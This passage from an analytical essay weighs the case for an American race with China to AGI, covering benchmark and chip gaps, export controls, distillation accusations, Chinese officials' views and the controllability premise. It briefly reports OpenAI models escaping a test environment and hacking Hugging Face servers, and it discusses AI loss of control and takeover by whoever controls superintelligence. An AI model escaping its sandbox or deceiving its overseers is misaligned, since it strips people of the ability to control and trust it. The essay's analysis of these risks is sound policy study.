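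Pruet and colleagues consider two countries, one ahead in AI and one permanently behind. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the country behind has little reason to attack, because war would leave it worse off than waiting. If a decisive advantage could arrive abruptly, the country behind may prefer to attack the leader's AI projects while it still can. Uncertainty increases the risk of an attack, since important discoveries could take place inside a data centre where outsiders see almost nothing.

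The version of premise 1 in which a lead of a few months is decisive makes racing look most urgent, but it also gives the other side its strongest motive to strike first. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics on what China might do if it believed American companies were close to AGI. The possibilities included action against Taiwan, attacks on American interests, and disruption of the American AI effort before its advantage became durable.

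## How large the American lead is and how China could close it

Premise 2 is that China can reach AGI first. The case for racing requires China to be close enough to be a threat, but racing would be futile if nothing could stop China from catching up. American and Chinese AI models appear close in capability, but the US appears far ahead in chips. Much of the dispute over premise 2 is about how both can be true.

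### The gap between the models

Researchers often measure the American lead by how long Chinese models take to match the scores of American ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

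In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading American models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that it ranked third on a broad independent index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, it beat Anthropic's model on 12.

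Government testers were less impressed by Kimi K3. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the latest official comparison of the two countries' best models, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August. It measures only hacking ability. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The testers called these results preliminary and did not estimate the gap in months. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability for two slightly older Chinese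 models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Other analysts give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated 6% for June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%.

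The American lead can be measured as a percentage difference in test scores or as months of progress. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145, a difference of about 6%. Epoch AI also found that the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the same nine-point gap equals seven or eight months of progress. Percentage gaps also shrink when a test gets too easy, because the leader runs out of room to improve while the follower keeps gaining.

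Even the estimates in months are uncertain. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by eight points and by four months. But if models improve by 14 points a year, an eight-point gap equals nearly seven months. These comparisons also include only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, so the true American lead may be longer than the measured one.

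### The route Aschenbrenner expected

In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that China could close the gap by building power stations quickly, stealing algorithms and using chips made with a 7-nanometre process. Nvidia had used that generation for its A100 in 2020, and he considered it good enough.

China has an advantage over the United States in electricity supply. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He said China keeps 80% to 100% more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep about 15%. He also said China has a large supply of science graduates and a manufacturing and defence industry more than twice the size of America's.

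But power stations are useful for AI only if there are chips to power. Chhabra, who called the race "ours to lose", argued that China "meaningfully lags only on compute" and that access to chips and chipmaking tools is the most important factor American policy can control. He asked for tighter controls on both, limits on remote access to American chips and models, and common standards for trusted AI among allies.

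The 7-nanometre route has gone worse for China than Aschenbrenner expected. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, still makes chips of roughly that generation. Epoch AI calculates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits half as many transistors into a given area as the process that will make Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and its main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

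On algorithms, Aschenbrenner worried mostly about spies inside the labs. The copying American officials now complain about most happens from outside, through the same public services that paying customers use.

### How export controls work

The export controls of October 2022 banned sales to China of any AI chip as powerful as the A100. Chinese companies also may not hire foreign manufacturers to make advanced AI chips for them, including TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. They have to rely on factories in China, and those factories cannot legally buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. In December 2024 the United States extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI considers this memory the main limit on Huawei's production today.

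The most quoted measure of the result appears in *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published on 14 May 2026. Anthropic wrote that Huawei would produce just 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025 by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic did not mention that McGuire gave them as a ceiling. He calculated them by assuming that Huawei would make twice as many chips as the highest public estimates, and his median case was lower.

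| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2025 | In 2026 | In 2027 | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 5%, then 4%, then 2% |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | Under 3%, falling to 1% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | not given | Under 4% in 2026 |

Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that the case McGuire called "very aggressive" was close to the truth. It thinks Huawei did make 800,000 chips in 2025, and it expects 1.5 million in 2026, halfway between his two cases. It puts Huawei's share in 2026 at just under 4%, or 6% at the extreme. This supports Anthropic's number for 2026 as a central estimate, but not as a ceiling. The estimates give less support to Chhabra's testimony that American designers' chips probably outnumbered Chinese ones by two orders of magnitude. For 2025, Epoch AI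 counts 4.5 million chips from Nvidia and 800,000 from Huawei, a ratio of less than six.

Huawei may struggle to match its 2026 output in later years. Much of its earlier output used chip parts made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpiles of both to run out this year. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

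Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast when Nvidia's B200 was the leader. The gap in speed has since grown to almost seven times on paper, and Epoch AI expects it to exceed 17 times by 2027. Huawei partly compensates by linking hundreds of chips into one system.

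All these percentages compare one year's production at two companies. They leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which would make the American lead bigger, and the large number of chips Chinese labs use that Huawei did not make.

### Smuggled and rented chips

In the biggest known breach of the controls, TSMC made about three million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, for a Chinese company secretly acting for Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) equates them to about a million H100s, which is more computing power than Epoch AI expects from all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. By comparison, RAND put the usual estimates of smuggled chips in the tens of thousands. Smuggling may have grown since then. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion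 worth of servers to China.

Renting chips was simpler and, until recently, mostly legal. The controls applied to the sale of chips, so a Chinese company could use banned chips over the internet as long as they stayed in another country. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives passed a bill against the practice in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate did not pass it.

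On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department acted on its own. It now requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that the department would also require licences for chip sales to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), which it considers more likely than most to let chips leak.

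The United States has also loosened its chip controls. On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip with nine times the processing power that the controls normally allow. Six days earlier, Chhabra had urged senators to oppose this. McGuire estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

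But Beijing told companies not to buy them unless necessary. In April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. McGuire had thought that China's earlier refusal of a weaker chip was almost certainly a ploy to get a better one. China then refused the better one too, which suggests that it wants to end its dependence on Nvidia even if that hurts its AI companies, a strange choice for a government racing to AGI.

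### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, keeps the useful answers, and trains a weaker model on them. This takes fewer chips than training a model from scratch. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one example from 2024, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Distillation still takes computing power, and it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

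In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies took billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) over millions of requests, probably with the government's knowledge. They got around regional bans through a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations". The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

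The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025. DeepSeek released a later version of V3 that December, so the agencies may have been imprecise about the dates. The inconsistency is a reason to read the advisory with some care, given its strong claim about causes, though it does not refute the accusation.

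An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, saying it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, and Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes it as widely accepted in the industry. That is a fair point about the technique, but it doesn't address the charge that companies used false accounts and broke the terms of service.

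### Anthropic's two scenarios

In its paper, Anthropic agrees with Washington about why Chinese labs stay close to American ones. It argues that Chinese labs have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, and that they keep up despite a shortage of compute by evading export controls and distilling American models. It forecasts that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing both routes.

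In the first of two scenarios for 2028, the American lead in compute is growing, all the leading labs are American, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for models comparable to those that American labs release in 2028. Democracies have time to write the rules for AI, and Beijing has more reason to cooperate on safety.

In the second scenario, the loopholes have stayed open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI services around the world, and Chinese military hackers have got further into critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries.

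The second scenario is close to the present. Anthropic wrote that American models were "at least several months ahead" in May 2026, and in its bad outcome for 2028 they are still a few months ahead. The announcement that accompanied the paper warns of China "even overtaking America", but this doesn't happen in the scenario. In practice, Anthropic fears a close race in which companies on both sides cut corners on safety and governments hesitate to regulate. That may be a sensible worry, but it is different from the worry that China will reach AGI first. Anthropic also rejects the idea that the race has a finish line.

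### Far ahead and about to lose

Proponents use the same facts to argue both that the United States is far ahead and that it could soon lose. Both claims can be true if the first is about chips and the second is about models, but that wouldn't explain why such a large advantage in chips has produced such a small one in models.

A rough calculation shows how big the mismatch is. McGuire notes that the computing power needed to train a leading model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If nothing else mattered, a country with *R* times less computing power would be behind by

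ln *R* / ln 4.2 years.

Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, a gap that would put China 27 months behind. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That would put China 20 months behind, within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24. But the measured delay is only about seven months, which corresponds to a 2.3-fold gap in compute.

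Some of the difference would exist even without evasion or distillation, because a lab has to match only its rival's largest training run, not a whole country's supply of chips, and because methods get cheaper once somebody has shown that they work. Rented, smuggled and stockpiled chips account for another part, and distillation for another. Nobody has published a convincing breakdown, and the right policy depends on how large each part is. If evasion and distillation explain most of the difference, enforcement could produce something like Anthropic's first scenario, but if Chinese engineering explains most of it, even perfect enforcement would add only a few months to the American lead.

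Without such a breakdown, advocates of controls can cite a wide gap as evidence that the controls work and a narrow one as evidence that they have loopholes to close. Critics can also read either result in their favor, and Eye on China concludes that, on the face of it, the controls have failed to open a significant gap between leading models.

The new rule on data centres and the campaign against distillation offer a better test of Anthropic's view of the causes. If both are enforced and the delay grows well beyond a year by 2028, Anthropic was probably right. If it stays near seven months, Anthropic was probably wrong. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under this pressure, which would still be an ordinary gap for the past three years.

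The evidence for premise 2 is weaker than the alarm suggests. It shows that China can stay close, but no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023, and a company that trains its models on the answers of its rivals' models will find it hard to surpass them that way. To reach AGI first, China would probably need a discovery of its own, a much larger supply of chips, or an American slowdown that it did not join. Proponents can reasonably reply that the lead needs guarding, because any of these could happen within a few years and a seven-month lead leaves little room for a mistake.

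It is a weaker case for building faster. The three agencies allege that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July, less than seven weeks later. As long as Chinese labs can copy that quickly, every American release also helps them advance.

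## What China's leaders want and what they would do with a lead

Claims that China is racing to dominate the world with AI combine two questions that need separate evidence. The first is whether the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI before the United States. The second is what it would do if it succeeded, and the answer determines whether premise 3 is true. A government could want AGI for economic growth and never threaten anyone with it, or it could have no AGI programme, acquire the technology from its companies, and use it ruthlessly.

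### What Chinese labs are trying to build

Several AI experts used to insist that China wasn't "AGI-pilled", meaning that its government and labs weren't devoting much money or compute to building a machine smarter than human experts. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) consulted a dozen specialists and found that this certainty was weakening.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that his company works only on the main path to AGI and that its products are by-products. Li and Wen (2026) obtained a transcript of the talk for *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, and an institutional investor in DeepSeek told them it was genuine. Liang described progress as a staircase. Models had learned to reason in steps in 2025 and to act as agents in 2026, he said, and next they must learn continuously. He said a model that could do so would be able to do almost everything people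 do, including developing its own successor. He called that point a singularity and expected capable robots to come after it.

This is close to Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion. But Liang did not seem to expect the winner to take everything. He said that history would abandon any company that tried to keep the benefits of AI for itself. According to *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (Lin, 2026), he wanted to use a fraction of America's compute and shrink the gap between the two countries to six months, or three. He wanted to build AGI, but it isn't clear that he wanted to build it first.

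Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Thompson that Moonshot, like DeepSeek, names AGI as a goal, and that other Chinese labs talk on earnings calls about AI that improves itself. He called himself an outlier for taking these statements so seriously. He thinks the labs see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard work on alignment and security to the Americans and borrow the results.

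Thompson also quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Qian suggests that each country imagines AGI developing from its own strengths, which are factories in China and chips in the United States. If so, a Chinese effort to reach AGI might look to outsiders like ordinary industrial policy.

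### Plans, money and chips

Official Chinese plans emphasise using AI across the economy. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. The biggest recent policy is called "AI+", as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research. Sheehan also said that AI is now "far and away" the technology China's leaders care about most. But in his account, Americans interpret every advance as a sign of how close AGI is, while China's political leaders do not start from that conclusion.

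Some public money does go to a company that wants AGI. A national AI industry fund joined DeepSeek's first outside funding round in June 2026. Lin reports that the round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) but doesn't say how much came from the fund. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, more than anyone else, and the other investors included Tencent and the battery maker CATL. This looks more like a government buying a share of a promising company than one running a crash programme. Even if Alexandr Wang were right that Beijing outspends Washington ten to one on putting AI to use, that would be weak evidence of a crash programme to build AGI.

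The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 at least brought general AI into official planning. But Beijing refused Nvidia's H200 chips, which suggests that it was in no great hurry.

### Lovely's check of the commission's claim

In November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report and found nothing to support Helberg's statement. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages that recommended an American race. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

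Lovely then looked at the State Council's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which people cite most often as proof of Chinese ambition. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the domestic AI industry, which he converted to about $190 billion. A commercial forecast already put China's AI market at $155 billion in 2030 and America's at $224 billion. The target therefore implied healthy industrial growth, whereas some forecasters think AGI could more than double income per person every year.

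He also found basic errors. The commission referred repeatedly to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. It defined AGI as AI that is "as good as or better than" people and also surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, so it was unclear what the proposed project had to achieve.

Lovely said he was not ruling out a Chinese rush to build AGI. One reader objected that a 2017 plan is nearly useless as a guide to what Chinese leaders privately believed in 2024, after almost everyone had changed their minds about AI. Lovely replied that the commission's failure to find evidence of one was itself fairly convincing. That seems partly right, because the commission had every reason to publish good evidence for its top recommendation, though it could not have published secret intelligence. His criticism of the 2024 report holds up, but Liang's talk and the new Five-Year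 Plan, which came later, make it harder to say that there is no sign of Chinese interest in AGI.

Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens, but by then the claim had helped to justify a large military build-up. A mistaken belief that China is racing to AGI could also start a race, because an American crash programme might persuade Beijing to join. Scholars call this a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look like threats to another.

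### What Beijing has said about losing control

Chinese officials have given different accounts of what they fear from AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the subject. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) noted that Chen did not mention human extinction. Chen was most worried about deepfakes and influence operations that could disturb social stability, followed by cyberattacks that could expose personal data. The next day a foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development as "fearmongering".

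The tone changed in November. On the 3rd, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). On the 16th, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing's essay on the global governance of AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not expect and even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet that authoritative, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

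The essay had precedents. In August 2024, Sheehan (2024) judged in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing, though it remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. In February 2026, a commentator for the *People's Daily* interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about superintelligence. China Daily published the conversation as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with "Better slow than sorry" in the headline.

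In July, *Qiushi*'s website commented on an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, apparently to find material about the test. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, concluded that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, but that refusing to develop AI was not the answer. Zhong also blamed the United States for leaving too much to the market and paying too little attention to safety.

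Qing's essay has the same mixture of alarm and rivalry. Its warning about survival is one sentence in a passage that also covers deepfakes, autonomous weapons, and attacks on water and power systems. Later Qing accuses "certain countries" of using export controls to break up the AI industry and of forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qing calls for safety "red lines" and for AI to remain under human control, but proposes no limit on training more powerful models. Qing suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. A shorter version published on Qiushi's website on 27 November, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), kept the warning about survival but cut most of the complaints about foreign governments.

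Texts like these are good evidence of what the Party is willing to have said in its name. A warning in *Qiushi* about losing control of AI probably makes it safer for Chinese officials and scientists to raise the subject, and it makes it harder to claim that nobody in Beijing has thought about it. But a published essay cannot show whether there is a secret programme, or how Xi would choose if safety and advantage conflicted. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a promise of *anquan* standards may refer to control of powerful models, to censorship, or to both.

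A government that fears AI may still race to build it. Aschenbrenner fears losing control of superintelligence but still wants the United States to build it first, and Chinese leaders could think the same way about China. He expects the Party to make an extraordinary effort once it "wakes up" to AGI. By that reasoning, an article in the Party's own journal about an intelligence explosion should worry him as much as it reassures safety advocates.

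*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that the official attacks on Amodei mostly concerned how he wrote about China, including his demand for tighter chip controls. What people say in private may be more informative. Some influential people in China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks.

The evidence shows that Chinese companies are pursuing AGI with some help from the state, and that the government ranks AI above every other technology. It doesn't show a national effort to reach AGI before the United States. Premise 2 could still be true without one, because a Chinese company could get there first whether or not the Party had planned it. The Party could then take over the company's models, and its intentions at that point would matter far more than any plan it has now.

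### The case from conduct

Aschenbrenner writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", and argues from the Party's record instead. It has put a million Uyghurs in camps in Xinjiang and crushed a free Hong Kong. It tracks phones, collects DNA, uses facial recognition and recruits citizens to report on their neighbours. Its police have called families in for questioning because a child overseas went to a protest. It has made Xi what Aschenbrenner calls "dictator-for-life". It threatens to take Taiwan by force and "reeducate" its people, and it seeks a world order centred on China. He adds that the Party still honours Mao Zedong, whose rule caused an estimated 40 to 80 million deaths.

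He allows that a Party with superintelligence might behave responsibly and leave other countries alone. But he thinks the history of such dictatorships makes this a bad bet.

Most of this record concerns people the Party already rules. It is strong evidence of how the Party would use superintelligence inside China, where it has used each new surveillance tool as it became available. There is less evidence of how the Party would treat other countries, but its stance on Taiwan, its intimidation of Chinese people abroad and its ambition for a new world order are serious.

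### Rule without people

The lock-in argument is that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Every dictator so far has needed a great many soldiers to fire on crowds, police officers to make arrests and informers to report on people. Any of them may refuse, desert or join a coup. Rulers pay for their help and constantly worry about losing it.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would replace these people one group at a time. Millions of robotic police officers could patrol the streets. AI systems loyal to the ruler could assess each citizen for signs of dissent, using lie detection that rarely failed. A robotic army could be perfectly obedient to one person. A popular uprising or palace coup would then have no armed support, and the ruler could enforce the Party's version of the truth indefinitely.

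Some threats to the ruler would remain. When Xi dies, somebody will have to inherit the codes or passwords that control the machines, so a succession struggle could become a struggle for control of the robots. Anyone who hacked the robot army could also command it. The whole scheme assumes that the ruler can make superintelligence reliably loyal, which is a form of premise 4, and if alignment fails, he loses control along with everybody else.

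A bigger problem with using lock-in as a reason to race is that a regime does not have to reach AGI first to use it at home. If China got there two years after the United States, its government could still build the same robotic police. An American victory would prevent this only if the United States used its lead to keep the technology from China or to force political change there, and both would mean coercing a nuclear power. Lock-in is a very good reason to fear AGI in the Party's hands, but it supports racing mainly if the regime would extend its rule beyond China.

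Aschenbrenner's reason for fearing lock-in is less nationalistic than his rhetoric. He writes that he believes in freedom and democracy because he does not know what the right values are. People have often been confidently wrong, so he wants a world that can keep experimenting and correcting its errors. This principle is attractive, and it implies that permanent rule by any winner would be a disaster, even under well-meaning leaders, because nobody could correct their mistakes.

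### How uncertain intentions affect the case

An argument from unknown intentions can still be good. People insure their houses without expecting them to burn down, and states prepare for enemies who may never attack. The argument's strength depends on how likely the bad outcome is, how bad it would be, and what preventing it would require.

In the inequality set out earlier, *q* × *D* > *r* × *C*, intentions affect *q*, the amount by which racing lowers the probability of Chinese dominance. It is the product of three numbers:

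*q* = *a* × *s* × *p*.

Here *a* is how much racing lowers the chance that China reaches AGI first, *s* is the chance that being first is decisive, and *p* is the chance that China's leaders would use a decisive advantage to dominate others.

Suppose, for illustration, that racing lowers the chance of China being first by 20 percentage points, that being first has an even chance of giving a decisive advantage, and that racing raises the probability of loss of control by 5 points. The table shows how bad Chinese dominance would have to be for racing's expected benefit to equal its expected harm.

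| Chance that China would dominate others (*p*) | Reduction in the risk of dominance (*q*) | How bad dominance must be, compared with loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 5 times as bad |
| 25% | 2.5 points | twice as bad |
| 50% | 5 points | equally bad |
| 90% | 9 points | a little over half as bad |

So Aschenbrenner doesn't need to prove that the Party plans to rule the world. With these numbers, an even chance that it does would be enough to justify the race for someone who thought Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. A 10% chance would be enough only if dominance were five times as bad, and few people would say it was if loss of control meant extinction. Uncertainty about China's intentions therefore doesn't defeat the argument, but it does make it more sensitive to *r*, the added danger from AI itself. Proponents who stress how little anyone knows about Beijing's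 plans often treat that ignorance as a decisive reason to race.

### Does repression at home predict conquest abroad?

Critics can fairly say that many governments have been brutal to their own people without trying to conquer the world. The Party represses Uyghurs and Hong Kongers because it wants to stay in power, and foreigners mostly do not threaten its power. It also regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so even an invasion of Taiwan would not show that it wanted to conquer Japan or France.

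Some of Aschenbrenner's early readers went further, arguing that if repression is a means of keeping control, a regime that superintelligence had made secure would no longer need it and might try to improve its citizens' lives. Chinese leaders would say that improving their citizens' lives had always been their goal.

One reply is that leaders who have spent their lives acquiring power tend to want it for its own sake, and ideology mostly gives them reasons to keep it. Nothing in the argument implies that they would stop surveilling people once surveillance costs almost nothing. A second reply is that China may show restraint towards other countries because American alliances and nuclear weapons limit what it can do, and nobody has observed how the Party behaves without those limits. Taiwan is an example of how the Party treats a self-governing democracy when it believes it has a claim, and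 a government with overwhelming power could find other claims.

If China could disarm all its rivals, it would hardly need to invade them to dominate them. It could tell foreign governments whom to silence and what to sell, much as it already pressures the families of protesters abroad. This is not established, but it is the most plausible way the Party's known conduct could lead to the harm in premise 3.

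### Could an American monopoly be abused too?

The lock-in argument applies to any ruler with an obedient robotic army, including an elected one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, lists a human takeover "by whoever controls" superintelligence among the great challenges of the period. Aschenbrenner agrees that anyone would find it hard to resist the temptation to crush opposition. He hopes to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", who wrote the American constitution.

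The usual reply is correct that, today, the United States has courts, elections, a free press and a divided government, and China has none of these in a form that can stop its leader. But constitutional limits ultimately work because officials and soldiers refuse illegal orders, and AI would replace those people. The difference between the two countries would last only if Americans built equivalent checks into the control of the AI systems before anyone could use them to seize power.

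Donald Trump does not seem to think such checks are necessary. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He was responding to calls to slow AI development, not discussing the army, and he added that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Even so, a guardrail that depends on the president's own qualities does not protect against misuse by the president.

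History also gives some reason for doubt. The United States had a constitution and elections when it used its superior strength to remove many Native Americans from their land at gunpoint and put their children in schools meant to erase their languages, policies that officials often described as improvement.

This means that *p* should measure the difference in risk between the two governments, not that they are equally dangerous. If there were a 50% chance that China would abuse a decisive advantage and a 20% chance that the United States would abuse it just as badly, an American victory would remove 30 percentage points of risk, not 50. In the example above, *q* would fall from 5 points to 3, and Chinese dominance would have to be about 1.7 times as bad as loss of control to justify racing. Proponents can strengthen their case by making American abuse less likely.

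### Might a Chinese lead be tolerable?

A Chinese lead might also do less harm than Aschenbrenner assumes. One argument is that AGI could make China so rich without conquest that trying to seize more might not be worth the risk. Suppose that a country produces a fifth of the world's output, that AI multiplies world output by 100, and that each doubling of a country's wealth is worth the same to it as the last. The country becomes 100 times richer if it keeps its share and 500 times richer if it seizes everything. Measured in doublings, keeping its share gets it ln 100 / ln 500, or about 74%, of the largest possible gain. If a failed attempt at conquest would wipe out all the growth, an attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is above about 74%. If failure meant nuclear war, the chance would have to be higher still.

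This argument is weak because it assumes that governments want wealth. Status and security are relative, so growth cannot make two countries both the most powerful. Beijing threatens Taiwan for reasons other than needing its income. A decisive advantage would also, by definition, remove most of the risk that makes conquest a bad choice.

Another argument relies on the openness of Chinese AI. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, and Liang told investors that the published models are the same ones it runs itself. If a lab like DeepSeek reached AGI first and did the same, other countries would have the model almost at once, and nobody would have a monopoly. Chinese dominance would then not be the main danger, though there would be others, since terrorists could download the model too.

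But Liang's policy does not bind the Party. He defends openness partly on commercial grounds, because DeepSeek prices its services so low that competitors who run its models cannot make money. If the government discovered that one of these models could find enemy submarines, it would have an obvious reason to stop the next release, and no Chinese court or newspaper could prevent it from doing so.

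Sheehan is sceptical for a different reason. He told Thompson that he doubts superintelligence would give China a decisive advantage, and that nuclear specialists find the idea very hard to accept. If he is right, a China that came first would at most be dominant in conflicts below the nuclear level, though that might still be very bad for Taiwan. For an American deciding how much risk of losing control of AI to accept, the Party's intentions would then matter much less than its opportunities.

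## Whether the winner could control what it builds

Coming first is a victory only if someone can direct what the winner has built. Premise 4, the controllability premise, is that the United States and its allies could do so. This requires more than avoiding catastrophe, because Aschenbrenner's military scenarios depend on billions of automated scientists that work on the weapons their owners choose, report the results honestly and stop on command. Nobody could safely disarm a nuclear power with a superintelligence that did this nine days out of ten and pursued some aim of its own on the tenth, and its owners might not be able to tell when it was pursuing that aim.

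Proponents don't claim that developers can control AGI yet. Aschenbrenner regards alignment as unsolved but solvable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". So the premise is a prediction that developers will learn to control AI before it becomes too powerful to risk mistakes. More time would help, and a lead over China is the proponents' main way of getting it.

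### A lead as a safety margin

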